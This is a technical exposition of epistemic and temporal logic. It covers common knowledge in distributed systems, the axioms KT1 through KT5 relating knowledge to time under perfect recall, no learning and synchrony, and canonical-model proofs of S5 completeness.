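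Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) argue in *Common knowledge revisited* that the infinitely many levels in the definition of C do not explain the impossibility result. They cite a result of Fischer and Immerman that if each agent has only finitely many local states, Cφ is equivalent to E^kφ for some large enough k. A shortest chain never uses the same local state of an agent for two different steps, since one could skip everything in between, so the total number of local states limits its length. The impossibility result still applies to such systems, so some finite level of knowledge is already unattainable in them.

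### When every message arrives

Common knowledge can fail even if messages always arrive quickly. In an example of Halpern and Moses, R2 sends D2 a message that does not mention when he sent it, and it arrives either at once or one tick later. Let r_s be the run in which R2 sends it at time s and it arrives at once, and r′_s the run in which it arrives at s + 1. R2 cannot tell r_s from r′_s, because he does not observe the arrival. D2 cannot tell r′_s from r_(s+1), because the message arrives at s + 1 in both. So at any time t there is a chain

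r₀ ∼R2 r′₀ ∼D2 r₁ ∼R2 r′₁ ∼D2 r₂ …

which eventually reaches a run in which R2 has not yet sent anything at time t. It never becomes common knowledge that he sent the message. Each tick adds one level of "R2 knows that D2 knows", whether a tick is a day or a nanosecond.

Uncertainty about the delay prevents the sending from becoming common knowledge. If every message took exactly one tick, the sending would be common knowledge one tick later. The same would be true if R2 and D2 shared a clock and the message included its sending time. D2 could then distinguish r′₀ from r₁, and after one tick he would have the message in both remaining runs.

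Common knowledge can arise only when every agent's local state changes at the same time. If some agent had the same local state at (r, n) and (r, n+1), those points would be one step apart, so Cφ would have the same truth value at both. Fagin and colleagues say that a system has **temporal imprecision** if, for every run r and time n, there are two agents i and j and a point at which i has the same local state as at (r, n) and j has the same local state as at (r, n+1). Then (r, n+1) is two steps from (r, n), so by induction every point of a run is reachable from its start, and no fact becomes common knowledge during the run. They argue that all practical systems are like this on a fine enough time scale, because there is always some uncertainty about clocks and message delays.

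### Weaker notions that agents can attain

Cφ is the greatest fixed point of X ⇔ E(φ ∧ X), so one can weaken it by replacing E with a weaker operator. Halpern and Moses define three variants this way.

| | Each agent knows φ … | Supports | Can arise from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | at some moment in an interval of length ε around the present | actions at most ε apart | a broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of one another |
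| eventual common knowledge | at some time during the run | if one agent acts, all act at some time | a broadcast that reaches everyone, with no time limit |
| timestamped common knowledge | when its own clock reads T | everyone acting at T on their own clocks | a dated message, with known limits on delays and clock differences |

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on how closely the clocks agree. It is the same as ordinary common knowledge at time T if the clocks always agree, and it implies ε-common knowledge if they differ by at most ε.

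How closely the generals can coordinate their attacks depends on the messenger. If he always arrives within ε, A can send "attack" and attack immediately, and B can attack when the message arrives, at most ε later. If he always arrives but may take any length of time, the same protocol ensures only that B attacks eventually, and no protocol can do better. If he might never arrive, Halpern and Moses prove that under any protocol ensuring that whenever one general attacks the other eventually does, neither ever attacks.

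The fixed-point definition of eventual common knowledge is essential. Suppose A wants to attack, every messenger gets through, and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever. Then every level of "everyone will know that everyone will know … that A wants to attack" is true from the start. Yet A's wish never becomes eventual common knowledge, because it would not have become so if no messenger had got through.

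### How people coordinate anyway

People coordinate when they shake hands on deals and hold meetings, and it seems absurd that nobody ever gains common knowledge from this. Halpern and Moses reply in part that most coordination doesn't need perfect simultaneity, so weaker notions of common knowledge are enough. They also note that agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe contradicts that assumption.

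Fagin and colleagues add that whether common knowledge arises depends on how finely a model divides time. In a model of the muddy children that proceeds in rounds, the children all hear the father in the same round, and his statement becomes common knowledge. In a finer model, where each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process the statement, it never becomes common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues consider the coarse model adequate if the behavior of interest is the same in both. Suppose each child that sees k muddy foreheads says "no" to the first k questions and "yes" after that. Provided no child hears another's answer before giving its own, every child in either model says "yes" exactly when it knows whether it is muddy. The coarse model is therefore adequate, unless the children must also answer at exactly the same instant.

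This seems right for the children, but it makes common knowledge partly a matter of the modeler's choice, and it does nothing for Gray's generals, since a lost message is lost at any time scale. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, instead define common knowledge by what each agent knows when a particular event happens to it. Suppose a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note and never fails. When the sender releases it, she knows that the receiver will know the contents when it arrives, that he will then know that she knew this at the release, and so on without end. On the new definition the contents are common knowledge between them, even though the two events are hours apart. This kind of common knowledge requires that any run containing one of the events also contain the other, though perhaps at a different time. Generals whose emissary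 always arrives within two hours can use it to prepare for an attack at sundown, but Gray's generals cannot, because their messenger may never arrive.

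## Clocks, memory and learning as axioms

Someone who knows today that the shop will be closed tomorrow will usually know tomorrow that it is closed, unless she forgets in the meantime or loses track of the date. The axioms so far cover neither case, because none of them connects K_i with ○ or U. Halpern and colleagues study four properties that affect such connections: whether agents know the time, whether they remember, whether they learn, and whether all runs start alike.

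### Four properties

The **local-state sequence** of agent i at a point (r, n) lists i's local states in r from time 0 to n, omitting consecutive repetitions. If i's states at times 0 to 4 are l, l, l′, l, l, the sequence at (r, 4) is l, l′, l. The *future* local-state sequence lists i's states from time n on, again without consecutive repetitions.

- A system is **synchronous** if (r, n) ∼i (r′, n′) implies n = n′, for every agent i.
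- Agent i has **perfect recall** if it has the same local-state sequence at any two points that it cannot distinguish.
- Agent i **does not learn** if it has the same future local-state sequence at any two points that it cannot distinguish.
- A system has a **unique initial state** if r(0) = r′(0) for all runs r and r′, so the environment and every agent always start in the same state.

The table lists one agent's local states at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subscripts are clock readings, and the dots mean that the last letter repeats forever.

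| Property | Runs that satisfy it | Runs that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | a₀ b₁ d₂ d₃ … and a₀ c₁ d₂ d₃ … | a a b b …, where the agent is in state a at times 0 and 1 |
| Perfect recall | a a b b … and a b b b … | a b d d … and a c d d …, where two different pasts lead to d |
| No learning | a a b b … and a b b b … | a b b b … and a c c c …, where a leads to two different futures |
| Unique initial state | a b b b … and a c c c … | a c c c … and b c c c … |

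The six-run example is synchronous, and both agents have perfect recall, since their local states include the time and they never discard anything they have recorded. It has no unique initial state, because S starts with either 0 or 1. R learns, because its state is (0, –) at the start of every run but differs between L₀ and A₀ from time 1 on.

An agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge. At (D₀, 1), for example, S knows that it has not received an acknowledgement, and at time 2 this is no longer true. Such an agent also need not remember how long it spent in each state. Perfect recall is still a demanding assumption, because an agent whose history can grow forever needs infinitely many local states. Fagin and colleagues call a finite-state machine the canonical example of a machine that forgets, though they add that bounded memory suffices if the interaction is short enough to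 store.

The no-learning condition goes back to Ladner and Reif's 1986 work on blindfold games, in which a player carries out a fixed sequence of moves without feedback but may be unsure how far along the game is. Such an agent can still come to know new facts. In a system whose only run is a a b b …, the agent comes to know at time 2 that at least two ticks have passed, but it knew from the start that it would come to know this.

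### Clocks alone, or a common start alone

S5^U_m is complete for the class of all systems. Halpern and colleagues prove that it is also complete for synchronous systems, for systems with a unique initial state, and for systems with both properties, so neither property makes any new formula valid. The same holds in the language with common knowledge when we add C1, C2 and RC1.

This follows if any system can be converted into one with the required property without changing the truth values of formulas, because every satisfiable formula is then satisfiable in a system with that property.

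To give a system a unique initial state, Halpern and colleagues add one moment to the beginning of each run, where every agent has the same new local state, which never occurs again, and the environment is in some fixed state. Everything that happened at time n in the old run r happens at time n + 1 in the new run r⁺. The same formulas are true at (r, n) and (r⁺, n + 1), because the two points have the same future and no agent confuses the new moment with a later one. The conversion preserves clocks and perfect recall, but the no learning condition can fail, because an agent whose initial state differed between runs now learns at time 1 which of those states it was in.

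To make any system synchronous, we can shift its runs and give every agent a clock. For each run r and each integer d, we make a copy of r in which everything happens d ticks later. If d is positive, the copy begins with d blank moments, and if d is negative, it omits the first |d| moments of r. At time t in the copy, an agent's local state consists of t and its state at the corresponding moment of r, or t and a blank during the blank moments.

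The new system is synchronous, and each copy of a point satisfies the same formulas as the original. This holds for ○ and U because the points after a copy are copies of the points after the original. For K_i, suppose that i has the local state (t, l). Then i considers possible the copies, at time t, of the points where its original local state was l. Every such point has a copy at time t because we included all shifts, so i considers possible copies of exactly the points it considered possible before. It knows the time in the copy but not how far the copy is shifted. Halpern and colleagues use blank moments in the same way in their completeness proof.

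This conversion destroys perfect recall, because an agent in state (3, l) cannot tell a copy that was blank until a moment ago from one in which the agent has been in three other states. So clocks could still make a difference when agents have perfect recall, and in fact they do.

### Knowing tomorrow what one knew about tomorrow

Five axioms connect knowledge and time. In KT3, L_i φ is short for ¬K_i ¬φ, which means that i considers φ possible.

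| | In symbols | In words | Valid with |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT1 | K_i □φ ⇒ □K_i φ | if an agent knows that φ will always be true, it will always know φ | perfect recall |
| KT2 | K_i ○φ ⇒ ○K_i φ | if an agent knows that φ will be true next, it will know φ next | perfect recall and synchrony |
| KT3 | K_i φ₁ ∧ ○(K_i φ₂ ∧ ¬K_i φ₃) ⇒ L_i(K_i φ₁ U [K_i φ₂ U ¬φ₃]) | if an agent knows φ₁, and next will know φ₂ but not φ₃, it considers it possible that it will know φ₁ until it knows φ₂, and then know φ₂ until φ₃ is false | perfect recall |
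| KT4 | K_i φ₁ U K_i φ₂ ⇒ K_i(K_i φ₁ U K_i φ₂) | if an agent will know φ₁ until it knows φ₂, it knows that this is so | no learning |
| KT5 | ○K_i φ ⇒ K_i ○φ | if an agent will know φ next, it already knows that φ will be true next | no learning and synchrony |

KT2 and KT5 are the easiest to prove sound. In a synchronous system an agent's local state changes at every tick, so there are no repetitions to omit from local-state sequences. The sequence at (r, n + 1) is simply r_i(0), …, r_i(n + 1). It follows that

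- with perfect recall, (r, n + 1) ∼i (r′, n + 1) implies (r, n) ∼i (r′, n);
- with no learning, (r, n) ∼i (r′, n) implies (r, n + 1) ∼i (r′, n + 1).

*Soundness of KT2.* Suppose K_i ○φ is true at (r, n), and let (r′, m) be any point that i cannot distinguish from (r, n + 1). By synchrony, m = n + 1, and by perfect recall, (r, n) ∼i (r′, n). Then ○φ is true at (r′, n), so φ is true at (r′, n + 1). Since (r′, m) was arbitrary, K_i φ is true at (r, n + 1).

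*Soundness of KT5.* Suppose ○K_i φ is true at (r, n). Take any point that i cannot distinguish from (r, n). By synchrony it has the form (r′, n), and since i does not learn, (r, n + 1) ∼i (r′, n + 1). K_i φ is true at (r, n + 1), so φ is true at (r′, n + 1), and ○φ is true at (r′, n). Since the point was arbitrary, K_i ○φ is true at (r, n).

KT2 is valid in the six-run example, and it explains how S combines its knowledge of the protocol with the acknowledgement to learn that R knows the bit. At (D₀, 1), S cannot rule out L₀, A₀ or D₀. In each of these runs, if the acknowledgement has reached S by time 2, then R knows at time 2 that the bit is 0. So K_S ○(q ⇒ K_R p) is true at (D₀, 1). By KT2, K_S(q ⇒ K_R p) is then true at (D₀, 2). S has the acknowledgement by then, so it also knows q, and by K2 it knows K_R p.

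KT5 fails in the same example. At (D₀, 0), ○K_R p is true because R is about to receive the bit. But K_R ○p is false, because R cannot rule out D₁, where the bit is 1. An agent that receives informative messages cannot satisfy KT5, since it would have to know their contents before they arrive.

Without clocks, KT2 can fail even if the agent remembers everything. Consider again the system whose only run is a a b b …, and let φ be false at time 0 and true from time 1 on. At time 0 the agent is in state a, so it considers times 0 and 1 possible. Since φ is true one tick after each, K_i ○φ is true at time 0. At time 1 the agent is still in state a, so it still considers time 0 possible. Since φ is false at time 0, K_i φ is false at time 1, and therefore ○K_i φ is false at time 0. The agent has perfect recall, since its local-state sequence is a whenever it is in state a, and a, b whenever it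 is in state b. At time 0 it knows that φ will be true after the next tick, but at time 1 it cannot tell whether that tick has occurred.

KT5 fails in this system too, although the agent does not learn. Let ψ be false before time 2 and true from then on. At time 2 the agent enters state b, where it knows ψ. But at time 1 it still considers time 0 possible, and ψ is false one tick after time 0, so it does not know that ψ will be true at the next tick.

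A clock does not let an agent remember what it has observed. Huang and van der Meyden (2011), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, study agents that are aware only of the time and what they currently observe. Suppose such an agent watches a light that is red at time 0 in one run, green at time 0 in another, and off from time 1 on in both. At time 0 in the first run, the agent knows that at time 1 it will be true that the light started out red. At time 1, the agent sees only that the light is off and no longer knows that it started out red.

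### Memory without clocks

Ladner and Reif first discussed KT1, which is valid in all systems where agents have perfect recall. To see this, suppose K_i □φ is true at (r, n), and let (r′, k′) be any point that i cannot distinguish from a later point (r, k). Because i has perfect recall, it has gone through the same states on the way to both points, so there is a time n′ ≤ k′ with (r′, n′) ∼i (r, n). Then □φ is true at (r′, n′), so φ is true at (r′, k′). Therefore K_i φ is true at (r, k).

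Without clocks, S5^U_m with KT1 is not complete for systems with perfect recall. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that it was. KT1 looks like a natural replacement for KT2 in this setting, because an agent that doesn't know how many ticks have passed can still use a fact that will be true from now on. *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall* (van der Meyden, 1994) refuted the conjecture and gave a complete system, which uses KT3.

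A small system shows what is missing from KT1. It has one agent and three runs:

- r₁: a b b b …, with p false throughout;
- r₂: a c b b …, with p false throughout;
- r₃: a c b b …, with p true from time 2 on.

Let A be true exactly when the agent is in state a, and B exactly when it is in state b. The agent does not have perfect recall, because in state b it cannot tell whether it has been in state c.

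Every instance of KT1 is nonetheless true at every point. Suppose the agent knows □φ. Then it will always know φ, whichever state it is in. If it is in state a, □φ is true at the start of all three runs, so φ is true everywhere. If it is in state b, φ is true at every point where it has state b, and it will stay in that state. If it is in state c, □φ is true at time 1 in r₂ and r₃, so φ is true from then on in those runs. The agent will later be in state b, where it will also consider r₁ possible. But nothing changes in r₁ after time 1 or in r₂ after time 2, and the agent's state and the basic facts are the same in both, so the same formulas are true there. Since φ is true at those points in r₂, it is also true at those in r₁.

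KT3 fails at the start of r₁ if φ₁ is A, φ₂ is B and φ₃ is ¬p. The agent knows A. At time 1 it will know B, but it will not know ¬p, because it will consider r₃ possible. By KT3, the agent should at time 0 consider it possible that it will know A until it knows B, and then know B until p is true. This does not happen in any of the three runs. p is never true in r₁ or r₂, and in r₃ the agent passes through c, where it knows neither A nor B.

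S5^U_m with KT1 is therefore sound for this system and cannot prove this instance of KT3. But KT3 is valid whenever agents have perfect recall, so KT1 is not enough for completeness.

To prove KT3 sound, suppose its left side is true at (r, n). At (r, n + 1) the agent does not know φ₃, so φ₃ is false at some point (r′, n′) ∼i (r, n + 1). If the agent's state did not change between n and n + 1, it cannot distinguish (r′, n′) from (r, n) either, and the until formula is true at (r′, n′) because φ₃ is false there. If its state changed, say from a to b, then by perfect recall its local-state sequence in r′ up to n′ also ends with a, b. Let l be the last time before n′ when it was in state a in r′. It knows φ₁ at (r′, l), because it knows φ₁ whenever it is in state a. From l + 1 to n′ it is in state b, where it knows φ₂, and at n′ φ₃ is false. So the until formula is true at (r′, l), which the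 agent considers possible at (r, n).

KT1 follows from KT3. Setting φ₁ and φ₂ to *true* reduces KT3 to ○¬K_i φ₃ ⇒ ¬K_i □φ₃, which by T2 is equivalent to K_i □φ₃ ⇒ ○K_i φ₃. Substituting □φ for φ₃ gives K_i □φ ⇒ ○K_i □φ, since □□φ is equivalent to □φ. So an agent that knows □φ still knows it at every later moment, and RT2 then gives KT1.

When agents have clocks, KT2 makes KT3 unnecessary. Suppose the left side of KT3 is true. Then the agent will not know φ₃ at the next step, so by KT2 it now considers it possible that φ₃ will be false then. It also knows that it knows φ₁. It therefore considers possible a point where K_i φ₁ and ○¬φ₃ are both true, and the until formula in KT3 is true at any such point.

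### Two definitions of no learning

KT4 is sound for systems with no learning. The truth of each K_i formula depends only on i's local state, so the truth of K_i φ₁ U K_i φ₂ depends only on the sequence of local states i goes through from then on, not on how long i stays in each. If i does not learn, this sequence is the same at every point i considers possible, so i knows whether the until formula is true. When φ₁ is *true*, KT4 becomes ◇K_i φ ⇒ K_i ◇K_i φ, so an agent that will ever know φ already knows that it will. In the six-run example, R violates this at the start of D₀.

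In earlier papers, Halpern and Vardi defined no learning differently. There, agent i does not learn if, whenever (r, n) ∼i (r′, n′) and k ≥ n, there is some k′ ≥ n′ with (r, k) ∼i (r′, k′). So every state that i has in r at or after time n must also occur in r′ at or after time n′, but the order may be different. The same condition with ≤ in place of ≥ is equivalent to perfect recall, so it seemed reasonable to define no learning by reversing the direction of time.

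The equivalence does not carry over to the future. Consider two runs of a single agent:

- r₁: a b c b c b …
- r₂: a c b c b c …

The older condition is satisfied. The agent can confuse two points only if it has the same state at both. At time 0 in either run, the present and future states are a, b and c. At any later point they are b and c, which both keep recurring in both runs. So any two points the agent confuses have the same set of present and future states. But the future local-state sequences at time 0 are a, b, c, … in one run and a, c, b, … in the other, so the agent learns according to the newer definition.

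KT4 fails in this system. Let p be true exactly when the agent is in state a, and q exactly when it is in state b. In r₁, the agent knows p at the start and q at the next moment, so K_1 p U K_1 q is true at the start. In r₂, it knows p at the start but then enters c, where it knows neither p nor q, so the formula is false at the start. The agent cannot tell the two starts apart, so at the start of r₁ it does not know that the formula is true.

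The preprint of the paper by Halpern and colleagues gives the second run as a c d c d …, which does not work as an example because state b never occurs in it, so the older condition already fails at time 0. With b in place of d, the example supports their argument.

No such example is possible for the past, because every past has a first moment. A mismatch between two pasts can be pushed back only finitely many times, so Halpern and colleagues can prove the equivalence by induction on n + n′. In an infinite future, each mismatch can be resolved at a later point, and this can continue forever.

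The newer condition always implies the older one, and the two are equivalent if the system is synchronous or the agent has perfect recall. In a synchronous system, if (r, n) ∼i (r′, n), the older condition gives some k′ with (r, n + 1) ∼i (r′, k′), and k′ must be n + 1 by synchrony.

Halpern and colleagues had two reasons for the change. First, a blindfolded player who follows a fixed plan goes through its steps in the same order every time, and the example violates this. Second, they expected the older definition to need a more complicated axiom than KT4, though they did not look for one. I am wary of giving the second reason much weight on its own, since a simple axiom does not make a definition correct, but the blindfold case does favor the newer definition.

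### Which axioms are complete for which systems

Each row of the table lists what to add to S5^U_m to prove exactly the formulas valid in systems with the given properties. The last column applies if the systems also have a unique initial state. Halpern and colleagues prove the completeness results.

| Properties | Axioms to add | With a unique initial state as well |
|---|---|---|
| none, or synchrony | none | the same |
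| perfect recall | KT3 | the same |
| perfect recall, synchrony | KT2 | the same |
| no learning | KT4 | no complete axioms exist for two or more agents |
| no learning, perfect recall | KT3, KT4 | the same for one agent; no complete axioms exist for two or more |
| no learning, synchrony | KT5 | KT2, KT5 and K_i φ ⇔ K_1 φ |
| no learning, perfect recall, synchrony | KT2, KT5 | KT2, KT5 and K_i φ ⇔ K_1 φ |

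The formula K_i φ ⇔ K_1 φ means that all agents know the same things. If all runs start in the same global state, no agent can distinguish any two runs at time 0. If agents also have clocks and do not learn, they cannot distinguish the runs at any later time either. So at time n every agent knows exactly what is true at time n in all the runs. Perfect recall then holds, which is why the last two rows have the same entry in the last column. Common knowledge also reduces to the knowledge of agent 1.

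Halpern and colleagues remark that for a single agent, no learning and a unique initial state imply perfect recall. This is true with clocks but can fail without them. In a system whose only run is a b a b …, the agent does not learn, since the same states follow every a and every b. But it doesn't have perfect recall, because at time 2 it cannot rule out that it is at time 0. KT1 also fails if p is false only at time 0, since the agent knows □p at time 1 but does not know p at time 2. Their theorem for one agent is not affected because it assumes perfect recall, but it does not cover systems like this one.

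### Richer languages

Clocks alone add no axioms partly because the language's temporal operators, ○ and U, refer only to the present and future. Halpern and colleagues consider adding an operator ⊖, where ⊖φ is true if there was a previous moment and φ was true then. The formula ¬⊖*true* is true only at time 0, ⊖¬⊖*true* only at time 1, and so on, so for each m there is a formula "the time is m". In synchronous systems it is valid that if the time is m, every agent knows that the time is m. Without clocks this can fail, as it does in the run a a b b ….

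Such a language can also express a consequence of having a unique initial state. If all runs start in the same global state and an agent knows φ at time 0 in one run, it knows φ at time 0 in all of them, so every agent always knows that the first agent knew φ at time 0. In the six-run example, by contrast, S knows at the start of L₀ that the bit is 0, and R never finds out that S knew this. French, van der Meyden and Reynolds published a 2005 paper on axioms for both properties in logics with past time.

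Operators for the past also allow a simpler axiom for perfect recall. Let "φ since ψ" mean that ψ is true now or was true at some earlier time, and that φ has been true ever since. Then

(K_i φ₁ since K_i φ₂) ⇒ K_i(K_i φ₁ since K_i φ₂)

is valid in systems with perfect recall, for the same reason that KT4 is valid without learning. The truth of the left side depends only on the states that the agent has passed through, and these are the same at every point it considers possible. This is KT4 with the past in place of the future, and it shows more clearly than KT3 that perfect recall and no learning are mirror images. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding it to the usual axioms for knowledge and past time yields a complete system for perfect recall. Mikulás, Reynolds and French (2009), in *Axiomatizations for temporal epistemic logic with perfect recall over linear time*, extended the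 study of perfect recall with past and future operators to other kinds of time, including the integers, the rationals and the reals.

Another extension lets formulas refer to alternative futures. In his lectures, van der Meyden defines Aφ to be true when φ is true on every run that has had the same global states as the present one up to now. Since an agent's present local state is the same on all those runs, K_i φ ⇒ A K_i φ is valid in all systems. One again adds KT3 for perfect recall, and KT2 for perfect recall with clocks, to this axiom and the usual ones for branching time.

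## The canonical model for knowledge alone

The proofs of the completeness theorems in the last section all use models built out of formulas. The method is easiest to follow in the language without time, which has only basic facts, ¬, ∧ and K_1, …, K_m. To prove S5 complete for this language, we need to show that every consistent formula is true at some state of a Kripke model with equivalence relations. Fagin and colleagues use a single model, the **canonical model**, for all consistent formulas. Its states are sets of formulas, and it is defined so that a formula is true at a state exactly when it belongs to that set.

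### Extending a consistent set

For every formula φ, exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true at each state of a Kripke model. A set of formulas that serves as a state must therefore contain exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every φ, and a consistent set such as {p} does not.

A finite set of formulas is consistent if the conjunction of its members is, and an infinite set is consistent if all its finite subsets are. A consistent set is **maximal** if adding any further formula makes it inconsistent.

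**Lindenbaum's lemma.** Every consistent set F is contained in a maximal consistent set.

To prove this, we list all formulas of the language as ψ₁, ψ₂, …, which is possible because there are countably many. Starting from F, we go through the list and add each formula if the result is consistent. Let Γ be the union of the sets obtained at each stage. Every finite subset of Γ is contained in the set built by some stage, so it is consistent, and therefore Γ is consistent. If ψ_k is not in Γ, it was inconsistent with the set built by stage k, so it is also inconsistent with the larger set Γ.

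The result depends on the order of the list. If we start from {p}, the set we get contains K_1 p when K_1 p is the first formula on the list, and ¬K_1 p when ¬K_1 p is first.

A maximal consistent set Γ has three properties that make it behave like a state:

- it contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ, for every φ;
- it contains φ ∧ ψ exactly when it contains both φ and ψ;
- if S5 proves σ₁ ∧ … ∧ σ_k ⇒ φ and all the σ's are in Γ, then φ is in Γ.

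For the first claim, Γ cannot contain both φ and ¬φ because it is consistent. If it contained neither, then by maximality some finite part of Γ would be inconsistent with φ and another with ¬φ. Together they would be inconsistent with the tautology φ ∨ ¬φ, so Γ would be inconsistent. The other two claims follow from the first. For instance, if φ were missing from Γ in the third, then ¬φ would be in Γ, and Γ would contain the inconsistent set {σ₁, …, σ_k, ¬φ}.

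### The relation between sets

Agent i should consider Δ possible at Γ if nothing i knows at Γ rules out Δ. So we define Γ ∼i Δ to mean that whenever K_i φ is in Γ, φ is in Δ. A basic fact is true at Γ if it belongs to Γ.

It is not obvious that ∼i is an equivalence relation, and this is where the knowledge axioms come in. They imply that *Γ ∼i Δ exactly when Γ and Δ contain the same formulas of the form K_i φ.*

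The relation ∼i is an equivalence relation because Γ ∼i Δ holds exactly when Γ and Δ contain the same K_i-formulas. Suppose first that they contain the same K_i-formulas. If K_i φ is in Γ, it is in Δ, so φ is in Δ by K3. Hence Γ ∼i Δ. Conversely, suppose Γ ∼i Δ. If K_i φ is in Γ, then K_i K_i φ is in Γ by K4, so K_i φ is in Δ. If K_i φ is not in Γ, then ¬K_i φ is, and by K5 so is K_i ¬K_i φ. Hence ¬K_i φ is in Δ, and K_i φ is not.

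The method also works for weaker logics, because each axiom on its own gives the relations of the canonical model a particular property. K3 makes them reflexive, K4 makes them transitive, and K5 makes them *Euclidean*, which means that if an agent considers t and u possible at s, it considers u possible at t.

The S5 axioms can all be valid in a model whose possibility relation is not an equivalence relation. Fagin and colleagues give an example with one agent, one basic fact p, and two states s and t, where p is true at both. At either state the agent considers only t possible, so the relation is not reflexive at s. But the same formulas are true at s and t, so if the agent knows φ at s, φ is true at t and therefore at s. The other S5 axioms are also valid in this model. The axioms guarantee an equivalence relation only if they remain valid however we assign truth values to the basic facts.

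### The existence lemma and the truth lemma

If an agent does not know ψ at Γ, the model must contain a state that the agent considers possible and in which ψ is false.

**Existence lemma.** If K_i ψ is not in Γ, there is a maximal consistent set Δ with Γ ∼i Δ that contains ¬ψ.

*Proof.* Let N be the set of all φ such that K_i φ is in Γ. We show that N together with ¬ψ is consistent. If it were not, S5 would prove

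φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ_k ⇒ ψ

for some formulas φ₁, …, φ_k in N. By R2, S5 would also prove that i knows this implication, and repeated use of K2 would give

K_i φ₁ ∧ … ∧ K_i φ_k ⇒ K_i ψ.

Suppose K_i ψ is not in the maximal consistent set Γ, and let N be the set of all formulas φ such that K_i φ is in Γ. Then N ∪ {¬ψ} is consistent. Otherwise, some φ_1, …, φ_m in N would provably imply ψ, and by necessitation and distribution, K_i φ_1, …, K_i φ_m would provably imply K_i ψ. Every K_i φ_j is in Γ, so K_i ψ would be in Γ, contrary to assumption. By Lindenbaum's lemma, some maximal consistent set Δ contains N and ¬ψ. Since Δ contains N, Γ ∼_i Δ.

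**Truth lemma.** A formula is true at Γ in the canonical model exactly when it belongs to Γ.

*Proof.* We use induction on the length of the formula. For basic facts the claim holds by definition, and for ¬ and ∧ it follows from the first two properties of maximal consistent sets. For K_i ψ, we assume the claim holds for ψ. If K_i ψ is in Γ, then ψ is in every Δ with Γ ∼i Δ. By the induction hypothesis ψ is true at all of them, so K_i ψ is true at Γ. If K_i ψ is not in Γ, the existence lemma gives a Δ with Γ ∼i Δ that contains ¬ψ. Then ψ is false at Δ, so K_i ψ is false at Γ.

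Completeness follows at once. If φ is consistent, some maximal consistent set contains it, and φ is true there.

Several authors have checked this theorem with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5* (2019) describes a proof in Lean. *Formalization of PAL·S5 in Proof Assistant* (2020) covers several agents. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) builds on an Isabelle library whose general canonical model can be reused for logics with other axioms.

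### Strong and weak completeness

The argument also proves strong completeness, because Lindenbaum's lemma applies to infinite sets as well as finite ones. A system is **strongly complete** if, whenever φ is true at every state where all members of a set Σ are true, the system proves σ₁ ∧ … ∧ σ_k ⇒ φ for some σ₁, …, σ_k in Σ. It is **weakly complete** if this holds when Σ is empty, which is the sense of completeness used so far.

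S5 is strongly complete, meaning that if φ is true at every state of every S5 model where all of Σ is true, then S5 proves that the conjunction of some finite subset of Σ implies φ. If S5 proved no such implication, Σ together with ¬φ would be consistent, and some maximal consistent set would contain it. That set is a state of the canonical model, and all of Σ would be true there and φ false, which contradicts the assumption.

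The definition uses an implication, rather than allowing members of Σ as lines in a proof, because R2 applies only to provable formulas.

*Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) calls the canonical model universal, since any consistent set of assumptions about what agents know is true at one of its states. This makes the model infinite even with two agents and one basic fact p, because for each k some maximal consistent set contains E^k p but not E^(k+1) p.

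### The canonical model as an interpreted system

The earlier translation from Kripke models to constant runs applies to the canonical model, and here the local states have a natural reading. For each maximal consistent set Γ, let r_Γ be the run with

r_Γ(n) = (Γ_e, Γ_1, …, Γ_m) for every time n,

where Γ_e is the set of basic facts in Γ and Γ_i is the set of K_i-formulas in Γ. Agent i's local state is simply a list of everything i knows. It is the same in r_Γ and r_Δ exactly when Γ ∼i Δ, so every formula without time operators has the same truth value at (r_Γ, n) as at Γ. Different sets yield different runs, because every formula in the language is a combination, by ¬ and ∧, of basic facts and K_i-formulas.

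No local state in this system ever changes, so the agents have perfect recall and do not learn. If we add the time to every local state, the system becomes synchronous too, and formulas without time operators keep their truth values. So S5 remains complete for these formulas even if we assume all three properties.

Other restrictions do require new axioms. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2000), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, study systems in which every combination of the agents' local states occurs. One of their examples is a card game in which each player's hand comes from a separate deck. In this game, if Ann considers it possible that Bob knows p, then Bob knows that Ann considers p possible. S5 does not prove this principle, but it holds here because of how the hands are dealt. Let h be a hand that Ann thinks Bob may have and with which he would know p. Whatever hand Ann has,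 she could be facing h, and p is true in that case. The argument fails if both hands come from the same deck, because h may contain a card that Ann holds.

### A finite model by hand

To satisfy a single formula, we can use the maximal consistent subsets of a finite set of relevant formulas instead of all maximal consistent sets. These subsets are called **atoms**.

Take the formula p ∧ ¬K_1 p, "p is true and agent 1 does not know it". The list consists of p, K_1 p and their negations. Choosing one formula from each pair gives four sets, and K3 rules out {¬p, K_1 p}. The other three are consistent, since each is true at a state of some model, and they are the atoms:

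| Atom | Formulas | Agent 1's K_1-formulas | Considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p, K_1 p | K_1 p | a |
| b | p, ¬K_1 p | none | b, c |
| c | ¬p, ¬K_1 p | none | b, c |

At a, the agent considers only a possible, and p is true there, so K_1 p is true. At b and c, the agent considers c possible, and p is false there, so K_1 p is false. Every formula on the list is therefore true at exactly the atoms that contain it, and p ∧ ¬K_1 p is true at b. The model corresponds to an interpreted system with three constant runs. The agent could be a sensor that either reports p or reports nothing.

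For the finite model we must define b ∼1 c to mean that b and c contain the same K_1-formulas. Under the first definition, that φ is in Δ whenever K_1 φ is in Γ, the relation would not be transitive, because the agent would consider b possible at a, and c possible at b, but not c at a. The proof that the two definitions agree fails here because it uses K_1 K_1 p, which is not on the list. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues make the same change for S5. The existence lemma still holds, but its proof now also needs K4 and K5, because Δ must contain the same K_1-formulas as Γ.

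The full canonical model for one agent and the single basic fact p has four states. It splits c in two, according to whether the agent knows that p is false.

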